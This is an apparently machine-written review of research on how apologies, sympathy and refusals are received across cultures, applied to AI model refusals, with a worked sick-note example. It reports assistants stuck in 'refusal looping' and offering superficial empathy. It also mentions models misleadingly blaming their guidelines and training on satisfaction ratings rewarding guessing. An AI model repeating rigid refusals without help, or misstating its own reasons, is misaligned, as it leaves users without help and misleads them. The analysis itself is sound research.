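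There are well-known stories of such styles going wrong. McDonald's trained staff at its first Moscow restaurant to be friendly in the American way, and customers reportedly thought the staff were mocking them. A supermarket in Scotland stationed a "greeter" at the door to tell shoppers to "enjoy your shopping experience", which both staff and customers found ludicrous. The Hong Kong manager told Hultgren that the prescribed questions seemed somewhat inappropriate because Chinese callers were reluctant to give the information requested.

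The Scottish story is particularly useful because the words were ordinary English, with no translation involved, and still struck people as wrong. But these are anecdotes, mostly second-hand, and the Russian one is more than thirty years old. People can get used to a new custom, so their first reaction is a poor guide to how they would respond today.

Hultgren later changed her emphasis. In her thesis, she describes the style as culturally North American, but in her 2011 article, *Building rapport with customers across the world*, she argues that it is "more commercially than culturally marked". On this view, callers in both Copenhagen and Chicago associate "I understand your frustration" with a company.

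The two accounts suggest different remedies for AI developers. If users dislike the phrases because they sound American, developers could replace them with local forms of courtesy. If users dislike them because they sound corporate, an idiomatic Danish version would not help, and American users might dislike the original just as much. Both accounts could be partly true. Hultgren's evidence comes from manuals, recordings and staff, so to find out, researchers would have to ask customers in several countries what the phrases bring to mind.

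### What helps after a company has made a mistake?

In experiments on service recovery (what a company does and says after it has failed a customer), researchers ask customers in different countries for their reactions. They often measure fairness. Customers may judge whether the outcome was fair, such as a refund, whether the procedure was fair, including whether they had a chance to speak, and whether staff treated them with respect and gave them an honest explanation.

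Mattila and Patterson (2004), in *Service Recovery and Fairness Perceptions in Collectivist and Individualist Contexts*, compared customers in the United States with customers in Thailand and Malaysia. They varied compensation and explanations of what had gone wrong. Compensation made customers, particularly the Americans, see the outcome of their complaint as fairer. An explanation improved customers' reactions in both regions. Customers who felt fairly treated were more satisfied.

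This is encouraging for a model that can explain its refusals but can't offer compensation. It is also a reason for caution about the finding that people rate AI refusals mainly by how much help they still get. The experiment behind that finding used only participants in the United States, where compensation had the stronger effect in the service experiment. Partial compliance is something like compensation, so users elsewhere may value it less than Americans do. But the Thai and Malaysian results don't show whether this is true in Japan or China, and nobody in the service experiment had asked for anything harmful.

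How customers receive an explanation may also depend on their culture. Wang and Mattila (2011) studied failures in air travel and likewise found that customers felt more fairly treated when the failure was explained, but cultural background affected how they perceived particular types of explanation. The participants were students, who may complain differently from business travellers. Even so, the result suggests that it is risky to write one explanation and translate it for every country.

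There is less evidence about apologies, because researchers often combine them with something more useful. Mattila, in *The effectiveness of service recovery in a multi‐industry setting*, found that good recovery, such as an apology with tangible compensation, strongly increased satisfaction and loyalty among hair stylists' customers. The effect was smaller for restaurants and dry-cleaners. The apology and compensation came together, so customers might have been just as happy with the compensation alone. People who considered the failure serious also tended to see the company's response as less fair.

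### Why a refusing model has less to work with

A call-centre agent can often do something about the problem. If an airline has lost a suitcase, the agent can apologise and then trace it, offer money or pass the caller to a manager with more authority. A model that refuses on principle has no such error to correct, and a general assistant such as ChatGPT usually can't transfer the user to a manager. It can only offer a different kind of help, and a user who doesn't want that receives only sympathy.

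The explanation is different too. An airline that says a storm closed the airport is telling the passenger that nobody is to blame, or at least that the passenger isn't. If an AI refuses because the request would mean forging a doctor's statement, it is faulting the request. Explanations worked in both regions that Mattila and Patterson studied, but the company had let the customer down in every case. People may not be as grateful for an explanation of why they shouldn't have asked. The comparison is closer for refusals caused by a technical limit, since the model can truthfully say that the software is at fault.

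Callers can also distinguish the agent from the company. Someone who hears a weary agent read out "I understand your frustration" may suspect that the agent has no choice and feel some sympathy, or at least direct their anger at the management. But Cameron mentions surveys in which customers disliked dealing with someone who was obviously reading from a script. It is unclear whether they objected to the script or to the bad delivery.

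Users have less reason to excuse a model for a refusal than to excuse an employee, because the company trained the model as well as choosing the words. A model could still give the impression that it would have said yes if the rules allowed it, by writing "I wish I could help, but my guidelines don't allow it". That would be misleading if the training that produced the rule also left the model with no wish to do otherwise.

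Human agents can change what they have been told to say. The Danish agents dropped the set greeting when the queue was long, cut the acknowledgement and never thanked anyone for calling. Whatever their motives, they adapted an imported style before it reached the customer. The Scottish agents also adapted it, adding more deference than the friendly American model required. An AI model has no local staff to adapt its wording. If training gives it a habit of saying "I understand your frustration", and the habit carries over into Danish, every Danish user will get the phrase as often as training has made the model say it.

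## Is the same sympathy read differently from one country to another?

Studies of people suggest that the same sympathetic words are taken differently in different countries, so training one sympathetic phrase into a model for use everywhere may not be safe. Americans are more likely than Japanese people to hear an apology as an admission of guilt, and Germans are more comfortable than Americans with condolences that dwell on pain. The evidence on chatbots is thinner. Some humanlike features seem to please users in one country and put them off in another, but those results are tentative, and national differences in how people answer questionnaires can produce similar patterns.

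### What does an apology admit?

Maddux, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *Cultural Differences in the Function and Meaning of Apologies*, proposed that Americans apologise to accept blame, while Japanese people apologise to express remorse without settling who was at fault. They surveyed 38 American and 40 Japanese students, all women, using seven-point scales. The last column gives approximate values of Cohen's d.

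| Question | Japanese | Americans | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you apologise for something a co-worker did? | 4.2 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Does apologising mean admitting guilt? | 4.05 | 4.82 | 0.5 |
| Does an apology restore the apologiser's dignity? | 3.27 | 4.47 | 0.9 |

The Japanese students also reported more apologies in the previous week, 11.05 on average against 4.51. Their answers varied enormously, though, so a few students who apologised constantly may have raised the average, and the gap narrowly misses the usual cut-off for significance on a two-sided test.

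In a second study, 205 American and Japanese students watched a job interview with an accountant who had once filed an incorrect tax return. In one version she hadn't known the rules well enough, and in the other she had done it on purpose. In both, she accepted responsibility, apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again. The two groups trusted her about equally after the honest mistake. After the deliberate one, the Japanese students were more willing to rely on her (3.46 against 2.83, d = 0.8) and would have given her more responsibility (3.61 against 3.07, d = 0.7), although they rated her integrity about as low as the Americans did.

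Maddux and colleagues conclude that an apology after a deliberate wrong repairs trust better in Japan. But every participant heard an apology, so the experiment can't separate the effect of apologising from a general willingness to give a dishonest accountant another chance. The accountant also admitted responsibility outright, which an AI refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't write this" doesn't do.

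If the difference in meaning is real, an American may find it odd for an assistant to apologize when it believes it is right to refuse, while a Japanese user may take the same words as acknowledging an inconvenience. If OpenAI and Anthropic models have also come to apologize less in Japanese, they might lose more goodwill among Japanese speakers than among English speakers.

Nationality matters, but so does how well people know each other. In *Cross-cultural differences in apology*, a study of 376 people in the United States, China and Korea, participants from all three countries felt more obliged to apologise to a stranger than to a friend. It is hard to say whether an assistant that someone uses every day is more like a stranger or a friend.

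### Sad cards and hopeful cards

People in Germany and the United States express sympathy differently, although cultural psychology often groups both countries as "Western" and "individualistic". Koopmann-Holm and Tsai's *Focusing on the negative* (2014) reports four studies, which involved 525 students according to Stanford News (2015). The researchers first compared sympathy cards sold in both countries and found that the American cards contained more positive and less negative content than the German ones.

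*The Cultural Shaping of Compassion*, by Koopmann-Holm and Tsai, describes a study in which German and European American students imagined that an acquaintance's father had died and chose a card to send from each of three pairs. One card in each pair focused on pain ("A severe loss… take time to grieve") and the other on comfort ("Remembering… let time heal your soul"). Among the Germans, 72% chose at least one card focused on pain, compared with 37% of the European Americans.

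They attribute the difference to Americans' stronger wish to avoid negative feelings. To test this, they had students in both countries use a joystick either to push unpleasant images away or to pull them closer. Those who pushed the images away were less likely to choose a sad card afterwards. This shows that a wish to avoid negative feelings can change how people express sympathy, but not how much of the national difference it explains.

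For AI models, the sympathy people want to receive matters more than the sympathy they would send. When students imagined losing someone they loved and chose between two pairs of cards, 38% of the Germans and 16% of the European Americans wanted at least one sad card. This difference runs in the same direction as the one for sending, but 62% of the Germans wanted only hopeful cards, so a developer who gave every German user a mournful script would be following the preference of a minority.

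A refused request is also a much smaller trouble than a death, so someone who can't get a sick note may not want to hear either "this must be miserable" or "things will look up soon".

### Support without discussing the problem

Some people may prefer that nobody mentions their feelings. *Culture and Social Support* (Kim, Sherman and Taylor, 2008) distinguishes explicit support, where someone asks for advice, practical help or comfort, from implicit support, where someone draws comfort from other people without discussing the problem. Having dinner with friends after a bad day at work is implicit support if nobody talks about work.

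The main experiment behind the distinction is by Taylor, Welch and colleagues, in *Cultural Differences in the Impact of Social Support*. They told 81 undergraduates in the United States, 41 of them Asian or Asian American and 40 European American, that they would have to give a speech and do mental arithmetic. Before starting, each student did one of three writing tasks:

- In the explicit condition, they wrote a letter asking someone close to them for advice and support.
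- In the implicit condition, they wrote about a group they were close to.
- In the control condition, they recommended places for a campus tour.

The researchers measured how stressed the students felt and how much cortisol, a stress hormone, their saliva contained. They expressed the size of the effect as partial eta squared:

η²ₚ = SS(effect) / (SS(effect) + SS(error))

SS stands for "sum of squares", a measure of variation. The interaction is how much the result of a writing task depended on the student's cultural group. Its partial eta squared was 0.10 for both stress and cortisol, between the conventional values for a medium effect (0.06) and a large one (0.14).

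Among Asian and Asian American students, those who wrote the letter felt more stressed than those who wrote about their group, and had higher cortisol than those who wrote about the campus. The evidence that explicit support helps European Americans is weaker, because those who wrote the letter did not do significantly better than the control group on either measure. Each combination of task and cultural group had only about 14 students. The letters never got a reply, so the experiment tested asking for support rather than receiving it.

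Kim and colleagues also describe a week-long diary study in Korea and the United States. Koreans were more satisfied on days when they had contact with more people, whether or not they discussed their troubles, but they reported more regret and shame when they did discuss them. European Americans were more satisfied only when they had talked about their troubles with more people.

These findings suggest that "I understand how stressful this is" has another drawback, because it makes the user's feelings a topic. An assistant that refuses to write the sick note but drafts a message to the employer offers some support without discussing feelings.

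But the reasons people gave for not seeking support may not apply to chatbots. Asian Americans worried more than European Americans about burdening friends, losing face and disturbing the harmony of a group. Talking to a chatbot doesn't take up a friend's time, and the chatbot isn't part of their social group. So some people who would never confide in a colleague may find it easier to confide in a chatbot, and may welcome a sympathetic answer.

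### Warmer chatbots in ten countries

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes in their own languages, on everyday topics such as food. Afterwards, 78% rated it at least somewhat empathetic. But when asked in an open question what had made the chatbot seem human or not, only 5.5% mentioned empathy, while 32.1% mentioned the flow of the conversation and 22.5% the speed of the replies.

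People in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the chatbot as more humanlike than people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea did. The first group averaged 3.98 on a five-point scale and the second averaged 3.29, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 2,400 people, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. They varied two sets of features independently, which made four versions of the chatbot:

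- The design features were a human name and icon, informal language, emojis, and replies that varied in length and speed.
- The social features were empathy, warmth, follow-up questions and a personality that adapted to the user's.

To measure trust, they had each participant play a game with the chatbot. The participant received 100 points, worth real money, and sent x of them to the chatbot. The researchers tripled this amount, and the chatbot chose how many points, y, to return. The participant ended with:

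100 − x + y

The number of points people sent reflects how much they trusted the chatbot to share the gains. Across all six countries, people sent practically the same amount to the most humanlike version as to the least humanlike one (d = 0.002). The sample was large enough to rule out a difference of 0.2 or more. Judging by the chat logs, people engaged more with the humanlike version (d = 0.25).

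The results for individual countries varied more. In Brazil, humanlike design led people to report more trust in the chatbot, more desire to use it again and a stronger sense of it as a friend. Japanese participants reported less of all three. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people in Japan are used to humanlike machines and therefore quicker to notice when one seems false.

The drop among Japanese users came with the version that had the name, emojis and delays but no extra warmth. The drop may be a reason not to make a chatbot write like a casual friend in Japan, but it isn't evidence that Japanese users dislike sympathy.

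The country results are also exploratory, as the researchers stress. With about 100 people per version in each country, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 0.4 or more. The researchers compared three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries, making 108 comparisons. If the wording had no effect, about five of them would still have p-values below the usual 0.05 cut-off by chance.

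### An AI discussion partner in the United States and Latin America

Users may also reject a considerate chatbot because it seems to know too little about where they live. *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans* (Villanueva, Bobinac and colleagues, 2025) studied 316 people in the United States and 289 in Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Nicaragua. Participants discussed subjects such as abortion, the death penalty or genetically modified crops with a Llama chatbot in their native language. One version of the chatbot presented views held in the participant's own country, another presented views from a different culture, and a third kept defending one side.

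The researchers measured participants' intercultural empathy, meaning their empathy for people from other cultures, before and after the chat. A higher score therefore doesn't mean that the chatbot seemed more empathetic. Among Americans, the chatbot that presented several views was indirectly linked to greater intercultural empathy. People enjoyed the conversation with it more or were more satisfied with the chatbot, and those who felt this way showed more empathy. The researchers found no such link among Latin Americans.

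The researchers blame gaps in the model's cultural knowledge, and point out that only about 5% of its training data was in languages other than English. Latin American participants labelled replies "disrespectful" more often, whichever version they used. One Brazilian complained that a reply read like an essay for the national school exam.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't give any participants a better-informed chatbot to test it. One complaint the researchers quote, from a Colombian who wanted more about farmers' incomes, could have come from anyone who wanted a more detailed answer. The evidence for a difference between the groups is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. The estimated effect through enjoyment was 0.038 for Americans and 0.013 for Latin Americans, a difference well within the margin of error.

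The study shows that a chatbot can use a person's native language and still seem disrespectful to them. Translated sympathy may seem insincere if the rest of the reply doesn't fit the user's circumstances, for example if it recommends a kind of sick certificate that doesn't exist in their country.

### Does an empathy score mean the same thing in Chinese?

Almost all these comparisons rely on questionnaires, which can mislead. A translated question may differ slightly in meaning from the original, or people in different countries may mark the same opinion differently on the scale.

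In *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale*, Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dealt with both problems when they produced a Chinese version of a questionnaire about how empathetic a system seems. People rate its ten statements on a slider from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 100 ("strongly agree"). Six statements concern the system's emotional responsiveness, and four concern understanding and trust.

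For one statement, "The system sympathized with me", the translators chose the Chinese verb 共情 (*gòngqíng*), which is closer to shared understanding, because the obvious choice, 同情 (*tóngqíng*), often implies pity. The two versions may still differ a little, since an English speaker could agree that a system sympathized without thinking that it shared any understanding. A developer translating an empathy script would face the same problem, because a phrase that sounds kind in English could sound pitying in Chinese.

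To check whether the two versions measure the same thing, the researchers used a model that treats each answer as the sum of three parts:

answer = τ + λ × impression + error

The impression is how empathetic the system seems to the person, λ is how strongly a particular statement responds to that impression, and τ is the statement's starting point. The researchers tested three increasingly strict conditions:

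1. The same statements belong together in both languages (configural invariance).
2. Each statement has the same λ in both languages (metric invariance).
3. Each statement also has the same τ, so that people with the same impression should give the same answer on average (scalar invariance).

The Chinese version passed. As the conditions became stricter, one fit index, where 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.974 to 0.971 and then to 0.964, but another was slightly outside its recommended range throughout.

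Even so, while these tests can find a single statement that works differently in translation, they miss a tendency to move all ten answers in the same direction, which the model treats as a different impression.

The researchers showed videos of four systems to 200 Chinese speakers and 200 English speakers, with 50 people per video in each language. Two of the systems expressed emotion and understanding, and two only performed tasks. The table gives the median ratings.

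| System | English version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic game companion | 80.6 | 74.4 |
| Empathetic work companion | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| Plain game app | 34.5 | 60.0 |
| Plain work app | 14.1 | 58.3 |

The two groups' ratings of the empathetic systems didn't differ significantly, but the Chinese participants rated the plain ones much higher than the other group did. The empathetic work companion scored 56 points more than the plain app in English and 17 more in Chinese. The smaller gap in Chinese may not mean that adding sympathy makes less difference to Chinese users.

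Schmidmaier and colleagues offer another explanation. In earlier research, Chinese respondents were less inclined than British ones to disagree strongly with a statement, but just as willing to agree strongly. Two people could both think the work app shows no empathy, yet one might set the slider to 10 while the other, finding flat rejection too harsh, sets it to 50. Their scores would differ by 40 points even though they agree about the app.

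The gap could also come from recruitment, because the researchers found the two groups through different survey companies. The English-language group came from 20 countries, and 167 of its 200 members lived in the European Economic Area, so it wasn't a sample of Britons or Americans. A third possibility is a real cultural difference in how people interpret a system that shows no feeling. People in China may see it as businesslike rather than cold, which might make a plain refusal seem less unfriendly there than in Europe. The data can't show which explanation is right.

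Answering habits may affect the other studies too. Japanese students' average rating of whether an apology means guilt was 4.05, almost exactly the midpoint of the scale, which could reflect caution about taking sides. But the same students clearly disagreed that an apology restores dignity, which caution wouldn't explain. A preference for the middle of the scale might also lower the humanlike ratings in Japan and South Korea, but Americans and Germans gave lower ratings too.

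Comparing ratings within a country is safer than comparing them between countries. If Brazilians rate two versions of a chatbot, their habits in using the scale affect both ratings, though the difference can still shrink if people avoid one end of the scale. Researchers can avoid rating scales altogether by measuring behaviour, such as how many points people send in a trust game.

### What an experiment on refusals would need

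None of these comparisons between countries included an AI refusal, and the 480 people who rated different kinds of refusal were all in the United States. To find out whether the effect of a refusal's wording differs between countries, researchers would have to vary the wording and the country in the same experiment.

Participants could use an assistant for a paid task, such as preparing a job application, and the assistant would refuse one request. Everyone would get the same decision, reason and offer of other help. Some would also get an apology, some a sympathetic phrase, some both and some neither, with neutral words added to keep the length equal. Half of the refusals should come from a technical limit and half from a principle, because an apology may suit a technical limit better.

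Native speakers should write each version, since a Japanese refusal with the wrong verb forms would measure reactions to grammar as well as to sympathy. Adding a literal translation from English would help distinguish people who dislike sympathy from people who dislike imported phrasing. The study should include Germany, the United States and more than one Asian country, so that the results don't reduce to "East" and "West". Besides asking for ratings, the researchers should record whether people accept the other help offered, finish the task and choose the same assistant again.

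The result that matters is a difference between differences:

(sympathetic − plain, in country A) − (sympathetic − plain, in country B)

Such a result requires a large sample. For an even chance of error in either direction, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of people needed for each wording in each country is roughly:

n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

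An experiment comparing two wordings in two countries would need 784 people per wording in each country, or 3,136 in total, to reliably detect that sympathy helps by 0.2 standard deviations more in one country than in the other. With 100 people per wording in each country, it would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.56 standard deviations or more.

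## What happens when the refusal is repeated?

When researchers varied how often an AI system refused, giving a reason made rare refusals more satisfying but made no clear difference to frequent ones. It is less certain that sympathetic phrases also lose their effect when refusals are frequent, because the experiment didn't include any. The rest of the evidence comes from simulated users, interviews and airline passengers.

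### Two refusals or four

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people in the United States an AI system's replies to 18 general questions on subjects such as health and law. People rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. Each person saw zero, two or four refusals, and the remaining answers were half true and half false.

Every refusal used practically the same sentence, "I'm unable to answer that question." About half of the people who saw refusals were also given a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. The refusals contained no apology or sympathy.

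| Average satisfaction with refusals (1–5) | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two refusals in 18 replies | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals in 18 replies | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason for a refusal raised its average score by 0.68 points when refusals were rare. When they were frequent, the gain was about a quarter as large and not statistically significant. Even in the best case, explained refusals averaged less than 2 out of 5.

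Refusals without a reason scored the same whether there were two or four. The scores were already close to 1, the lowest possible rating, so they could hardly have fallen even if people had tired of the repetition.

The repeated wording may explain part of the result. People who saw two explained refusals saw each reason once, while people who saw four saw each reason twice, in the same words. The explanations may have lost their effect because the system refused too often, or because "conflicting information" sounded like a stock excuse the second time. Developers can make the reasons more specific if the wording is to blame, but better wording won't help much if people are reacting to the number of refusals. An experiment with four different reasons could distinguish between these causes.

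By the end of the session, the refusals had made no significant difference to people's overall rating of the system, which combined warmth, competence, trust, usefulness and willingness to use it again. This is surprising, because a refusal scored about 1.94 points less than an answer on average. Four refusals among 18 replies should therefore lower someone's average satisfaction by roughly:

4/18 × 1.94 ≈ 0.43

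Only people who strongly disliked uncertainty, a trait the researchers had measured beforehand, rated the refusing systems worse overall. People evidently didn't judge the system by averaging its replies.

The low stakes may have helped. The researchers chose the questions, so nobody went without an answer they needed, and the typical session lasted less than 17 minutes. Each refusal also concerned a new question. Being refused the same thing four times, such as a sick note, would probably bother someone more.

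Satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether a system should have refused. People in the experiment were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. A developer who trained a model on satisfaction ratings like these would reward it for guessing.

### Refusal loops

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, studied longer arguments by having a language model play the user. Most of these simulated users had done something wrong or were considering it, and they kept justifying themselves over six messages. They followed a set schedule of tones, starting tentatively, becoming judgemental and then angry, challenging the assistant directly, and ending in weary indifference.

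In one illustration, a user who has taken something from a shop asks why it matters, since the shop has insurance. The assistant replies, "I cannot encourage illegal behavior." The user objects that nobody is getting hurt, and the assistant repeats the sentence. Deng and colleagues call this "refusal looping" and say it leads to an "interactional dead end", in which the user escalates or leaves and the assistant does not change its position.

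They also describe "superficial empathy", in which an assistant says "I'm sorry to hear that you're struggling" and immediately adds "Stealing is never okay." The sympathy doesn't affect the advice, so a user can ignore it without losing anything.

The schedule of rising emotion made breakdowns more common. A breakdown here means any failure on the researchers' list, which also includes vague moralising and contradictory advice. With the schedule, the share of conversations with at least one breakdown rose from 64% to 77% for GPT-4o and from 79% to 91% for Llama 3 8B. Another language model labelled the breakdowns. Three people checked 100 of the labelled conversations and judged 92% of the labels appropriate by majority vote, but their agreement with one another was weak after correcting for chance (κ between 0.20 and 0.35).

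The simulation shows that models can get stuck repeating themselves under pressure. It can't show that this repetition makes people angry, because its schedule made the users angrier whatever the assistant replied. The five models are also old, dating from 2024 or earlier, and current models vary their refusals more than GPT-4o did.

One comparison is still useful for anyone thinking of training a model to be more sympathetic. Emotional-Llama 8B is a version of Llama 3 8B with extra training on emotional support. Deng and colleagues measured how much each model repeated itself within a conversation, partly by counting pairs of neighbouring words:

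Distinct-2 = number of different word pairs / total number of word pairs

A score of 1 means that the assistant never used the same pair twice.

| | Llama 3 8B | Emotional-Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-2 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Average length of a reply, in tokens (words or parts of words) | 70 | 112 |
| Empathy score from GPT-4o (1–10) | 6.47 | 6.81 |
| Empathy score from Gemini 2.5 (1–10) | 6.12 | 6.14 |

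The model with the extra training repeated itself more, and its empathy score from one of the two automatic judges was almost no higher. Longer replies reuse more word pairs regardless of training, so the training may not explain the whole drop in variety. But the result fits the idea that a model can learn to express sympathy with a few stock phrases, which become noticeable as a conversation goes on.

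As a remedy, Deng and colleagues propose "repair", a term from the study of conversation for how people get past a misunderstanding or disagreement. The assistant would keep its position but add something, such as an acknowledgement of the user's latest argument or a next step. They didn't test whether this works.

### What regular users learn to recognise

Interviews with real users suggest that experience changes how a refusal sounds. For *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), Tang, Qian and colleagues surveyed 53 people in the United States about refusals in conversations about mental health, then interviewed six users and ten mental health professionals. They divide the experience of a refusal into five stages:

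1. The user forms expectations of the assistant, from the news, from friends and from earlier conversations.
2. Something in the conversation triggers a refusal, sometimes because the assistant has misread what the user meant.
3. The user reads the wording of the refusal.
4. The assistant refers the user to other help.
5. The user accepts the refusal, argues, leaves or tries another assistant.

An experiment that shows people a single reply mainly covers the third stage. A refusal can feel quite different when it comes from an assistant that has been chatting warmly with someone for weeks. One user, who had come to think of ChatGPT as a friend, felt angry and sad when it wouldn't continue a conversation.

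Another interviewee, a regular user, distinguished "hard" refusals, in which the assistant says openly that it can't help, from "soft" ones, in which it steers the conversation elsewhere. She thought soft refusals might feel gentler to newcomers, but once she had learned to spot their "boilerplate language", they seemed like "camouflage". She preferred hard refusals because she knew at once what was happening, although she described feeling shame the first time she got one.

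This is one person's account, but it suggests why short experiments may overstate how well people receive a gentle script. Participants see the phrase for the first time, while a regular user may have seen it fifty times and know that a refusal comes next.

Time can also make a refusal more acceptable. Survey participants rated the effect of refusals in a set of scenarios from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average was 3.49 for the short term and 4.07, about neutral, for the long term. These ratings are opinions about scenarios, and only 13 of the 32 users surveyed had received such a refusal. In the interviews, though, the man who had lost his "friend" said ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help. Another user came to understand the refusal but still felt that nobody could help.

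Tang and colleagues point out that current refusal designs offer little guidance for when a user pushes back or persists. A psychologist they interviewed said that when she has to report a client's suicidal intentions, the client is often upset and feels that she has broken their trust, but she can try to rebuild it in later sessions. An assistant that repeats the same reply makes no attempt to rebuild trust.

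### When the user keeps saying no

Repetition is also a problem when a chatbot pushes back. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. In each, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. They counted how many times the user refused before the chatbot stopped recommending help.

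The averages ranged from 0.01 to 9.94. One chatbot almost always dropped the recommendation after the first refusal, while another nearly always kept making it until the end. The chatbots urged the user to seek help in 8,818 replies, but asked what was stopping them in only 173 (2%) of those.

People turn down help for different reasons, and asking might reveal them. Tang and colleagues interviewed one user who avoided a crisis line because it had checked her location. Giving her the number again would not address that concern, but if she explained why she avoided the line, an assistant could look for a service she was willing to use.

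The script allowed the simulated users only to decline, without giving a reason, so the study can't show that asking would have changed anyone's mind. Nepal and colleagues also say it is unclear how persistent a chatbot should be. When someone's life may be at risk, an annoying reminder can be better than tactful silence, so developers shouldn't set the number of reminders by user satisfaction alone.

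### The second failure and the third apology

*A Longitudinal Study of Complaining Customers' Evaluations of Multiple Service Failures and Recovery Efforts* (Maxham and Netemeyer, 2002) followed customers who complained to the same firm about two failures over 20 months. After one failure, a satisfactory response could leave customers with a higher opinion of the firm than they had before it, an effect known as the recovery paradox. After two failures, even good responses no longer produced this effect. Customers who got a poor response and then a good one ended up with a better opinion of the firm than those who got the good response first.

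If the same holds for AI models, a sympathetic first refusal won't compensate for a poor second reply, and a better second reply could make up for a clumsy start. However, these customers had experienced two separate failures, and the firm had tried to fix both. A user who gets the same refusal twice within a minute may see it as one event. According to *The Service Recovery Journey*, most researchers have treated a company's response to a failure as a single action, so evidence on later responses is scarce even in customer service.

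Marinova, Singh and Singh (2018), in *Frontline Problem-Solving Effectiveness*, analysed 102 conversations between passengers and airline staff, filmed for a television series at airports in Britain and the United States. They divided each conversation into two to five segments and counted words associated with solving the problem, such as "investigate" and "because", and words associated with what they call relational work, such as "sorry" and "appreciate". Assistants watched the film without sound and judged passengers' satisfaction from their faces and gestures.

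The table shows how strongly problem-solving talk was linked to satisfaction. "Little" and "much" relational work are two standard deviations below and above the average.

| Stage of the conversation | Little relational work | Average | Much relational work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.28 | 0.10 | −0.07 |
| Middle | 0.91 | 0.37 | −0.16 |
| End | 1.54 | 0.64 | −0.25 |

None of the figures in the last column differs significantly from zero. Where staff used a lot of courtesy and sympathy, their problem-solving had no detectable benefit at any stage. Where they used little, its benefit grew as the conversation went on. With t for the segment (1 to 5) and R for relational work in standard deviations from the average, the estimates come to about:

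link = −0.03 + 0.13t − 0.01R − 0.09tR

The last term grows with t, so the same amount of sympathy takes away more in the fifth segment than in the first. In Marinova and colleagues' explanation, passengers accept "I'm sorry" as customary at the start, but later they want progress, and further apologies seem to divert effort from finding a solution.

The film can't establish cause, since staff may apologise most when they have the least to offer. The researchers also ran an experiment with 568 Americans who had recently flown. Participants heard a recording about a lost bag or a missed flight. In every version, the passenger got the same outcome and staff used the same number of words.

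With little relational work, more problem-solving raised satisfaction by 0.78 points for the bag and 0.94 for the flight. With a lot of relational work, the gains were 0.21 for the bag, which wasn't significant, and 0.44 for the flight. Adding relational work to weak problem-solving made no significant difference to satisfaction, but adding it to strong problem-solving lowered satisfaction by about 0.4 points.

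In the earlier experiment, people preferred emotional replies to messages about events such as a death or insomnia, but these passengers had a practical problem and little time. A user who needs a document by this afternoon is more like the passengers.

Customers' satisfaction varied in the experiment even though the outcome never did. Marinova and colleagues conclude that customers value the effort to find several options, even when none is what they hoped for. Unlike airline staff, an assistant that refuses on principle isn't trying to deliver what the user asked for, but it can still make the effort to find other options.

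### The sick note in four rounds

Suppose the user who wants a sick note in a doctor's name doesn't accept the first refusal. The table compares an assistant that repeats its script with one that adds information until it has no more to add, then keeps its replies brief.

| What the user has just told the assistant | Repeated script | Changing replies |
|---|---|---|
| They want a sick note in a doctor's name. | "I understand how stressful this is. I'm sorry, but I can't write this. I can help you write to your employer." | "I'm sorry, but I can't write a note in a doctor's name, because no doctor has made that statement. I can help you write to your employer." |
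| They really were ill but couldn't get an appointment. | The same three sentences | "You may not need a doctor's note for a short absence. Which country do you work in, and how many days did you miss?" |
| They work in Britain, missed three days and must send something today. | The same three sentences | "In Britain you can certify up to seven days of illness yourself. You could send this: 'I was ill from Monday to Wednesday and am certifying the absence myself.'" |
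| A doctor's name would look better, so they want the note anyway. | The same three sentences | "I won't write it in a doctor's name. The message above is ready to send." |

Scripted sympathy does most of its harm when the assistant repeats it in a second refusal. The user has just explained themselves, partly to show that they are honest and have a reasonable need. Ignoring that explanation threatens their positive face more than the original refusal did. "I understand how stressful this is" also becomes harder to believe, because the assistant has shown no sign of understanding the user's message.

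In the other version, the assistant asks in the second round what stands in the way, which the chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested rarely did. The user's answer lets the assistant give actual help in the third round instead of just offering it. By the fourth round, the user has added a preference but no new fact, so the assistant has nothing to explain, and another apology would only delay its answer.

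With this strategy, a user who gets something new each time may learn that it is worth asking again. A fixed reply doesn't encourage this, and it is easy to recognise, which the regular user quoted earlier valued. The assistant can keep part of that advantage by changing the help it offers but not its decision. The refusal in the fourth round concerns the same thing as in the first, "a note in a doctor's name", so the user can see that the decision hasn't changed.

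The example also suits the strategy unusually well because many people in this position have a legitimate way to get what they need. Someone who keeps asking for malware has no equivalent of self-certification. The assistant would have nothing useful to add after one reply, so its answers should be short from the second round on. No experiment has compared these two ways of continuing, so the case for changing replies depends on indirect evidence from airports, interviews and simulations.

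### When the first no sounds like an opening

A user who grew up with ritual refusals, such as those of *taarof*, may ask again because they took the assistant's first no as an invitation to do so, especially if its warm wording sounded willing. This is an inference from how people behave with one another, and none of the studies described here tested it with AI models.

If the inference is right, repeating a refusal word for word confuses such a user. The Chinese dinner ritual works because the host's replies grow stronger or weaker from round to round. Three identical refusals don't change in this way, so the user can't tell whether the assistant is firm or is waiting for another request, and the sympathy in each reply may encourage them to try again.

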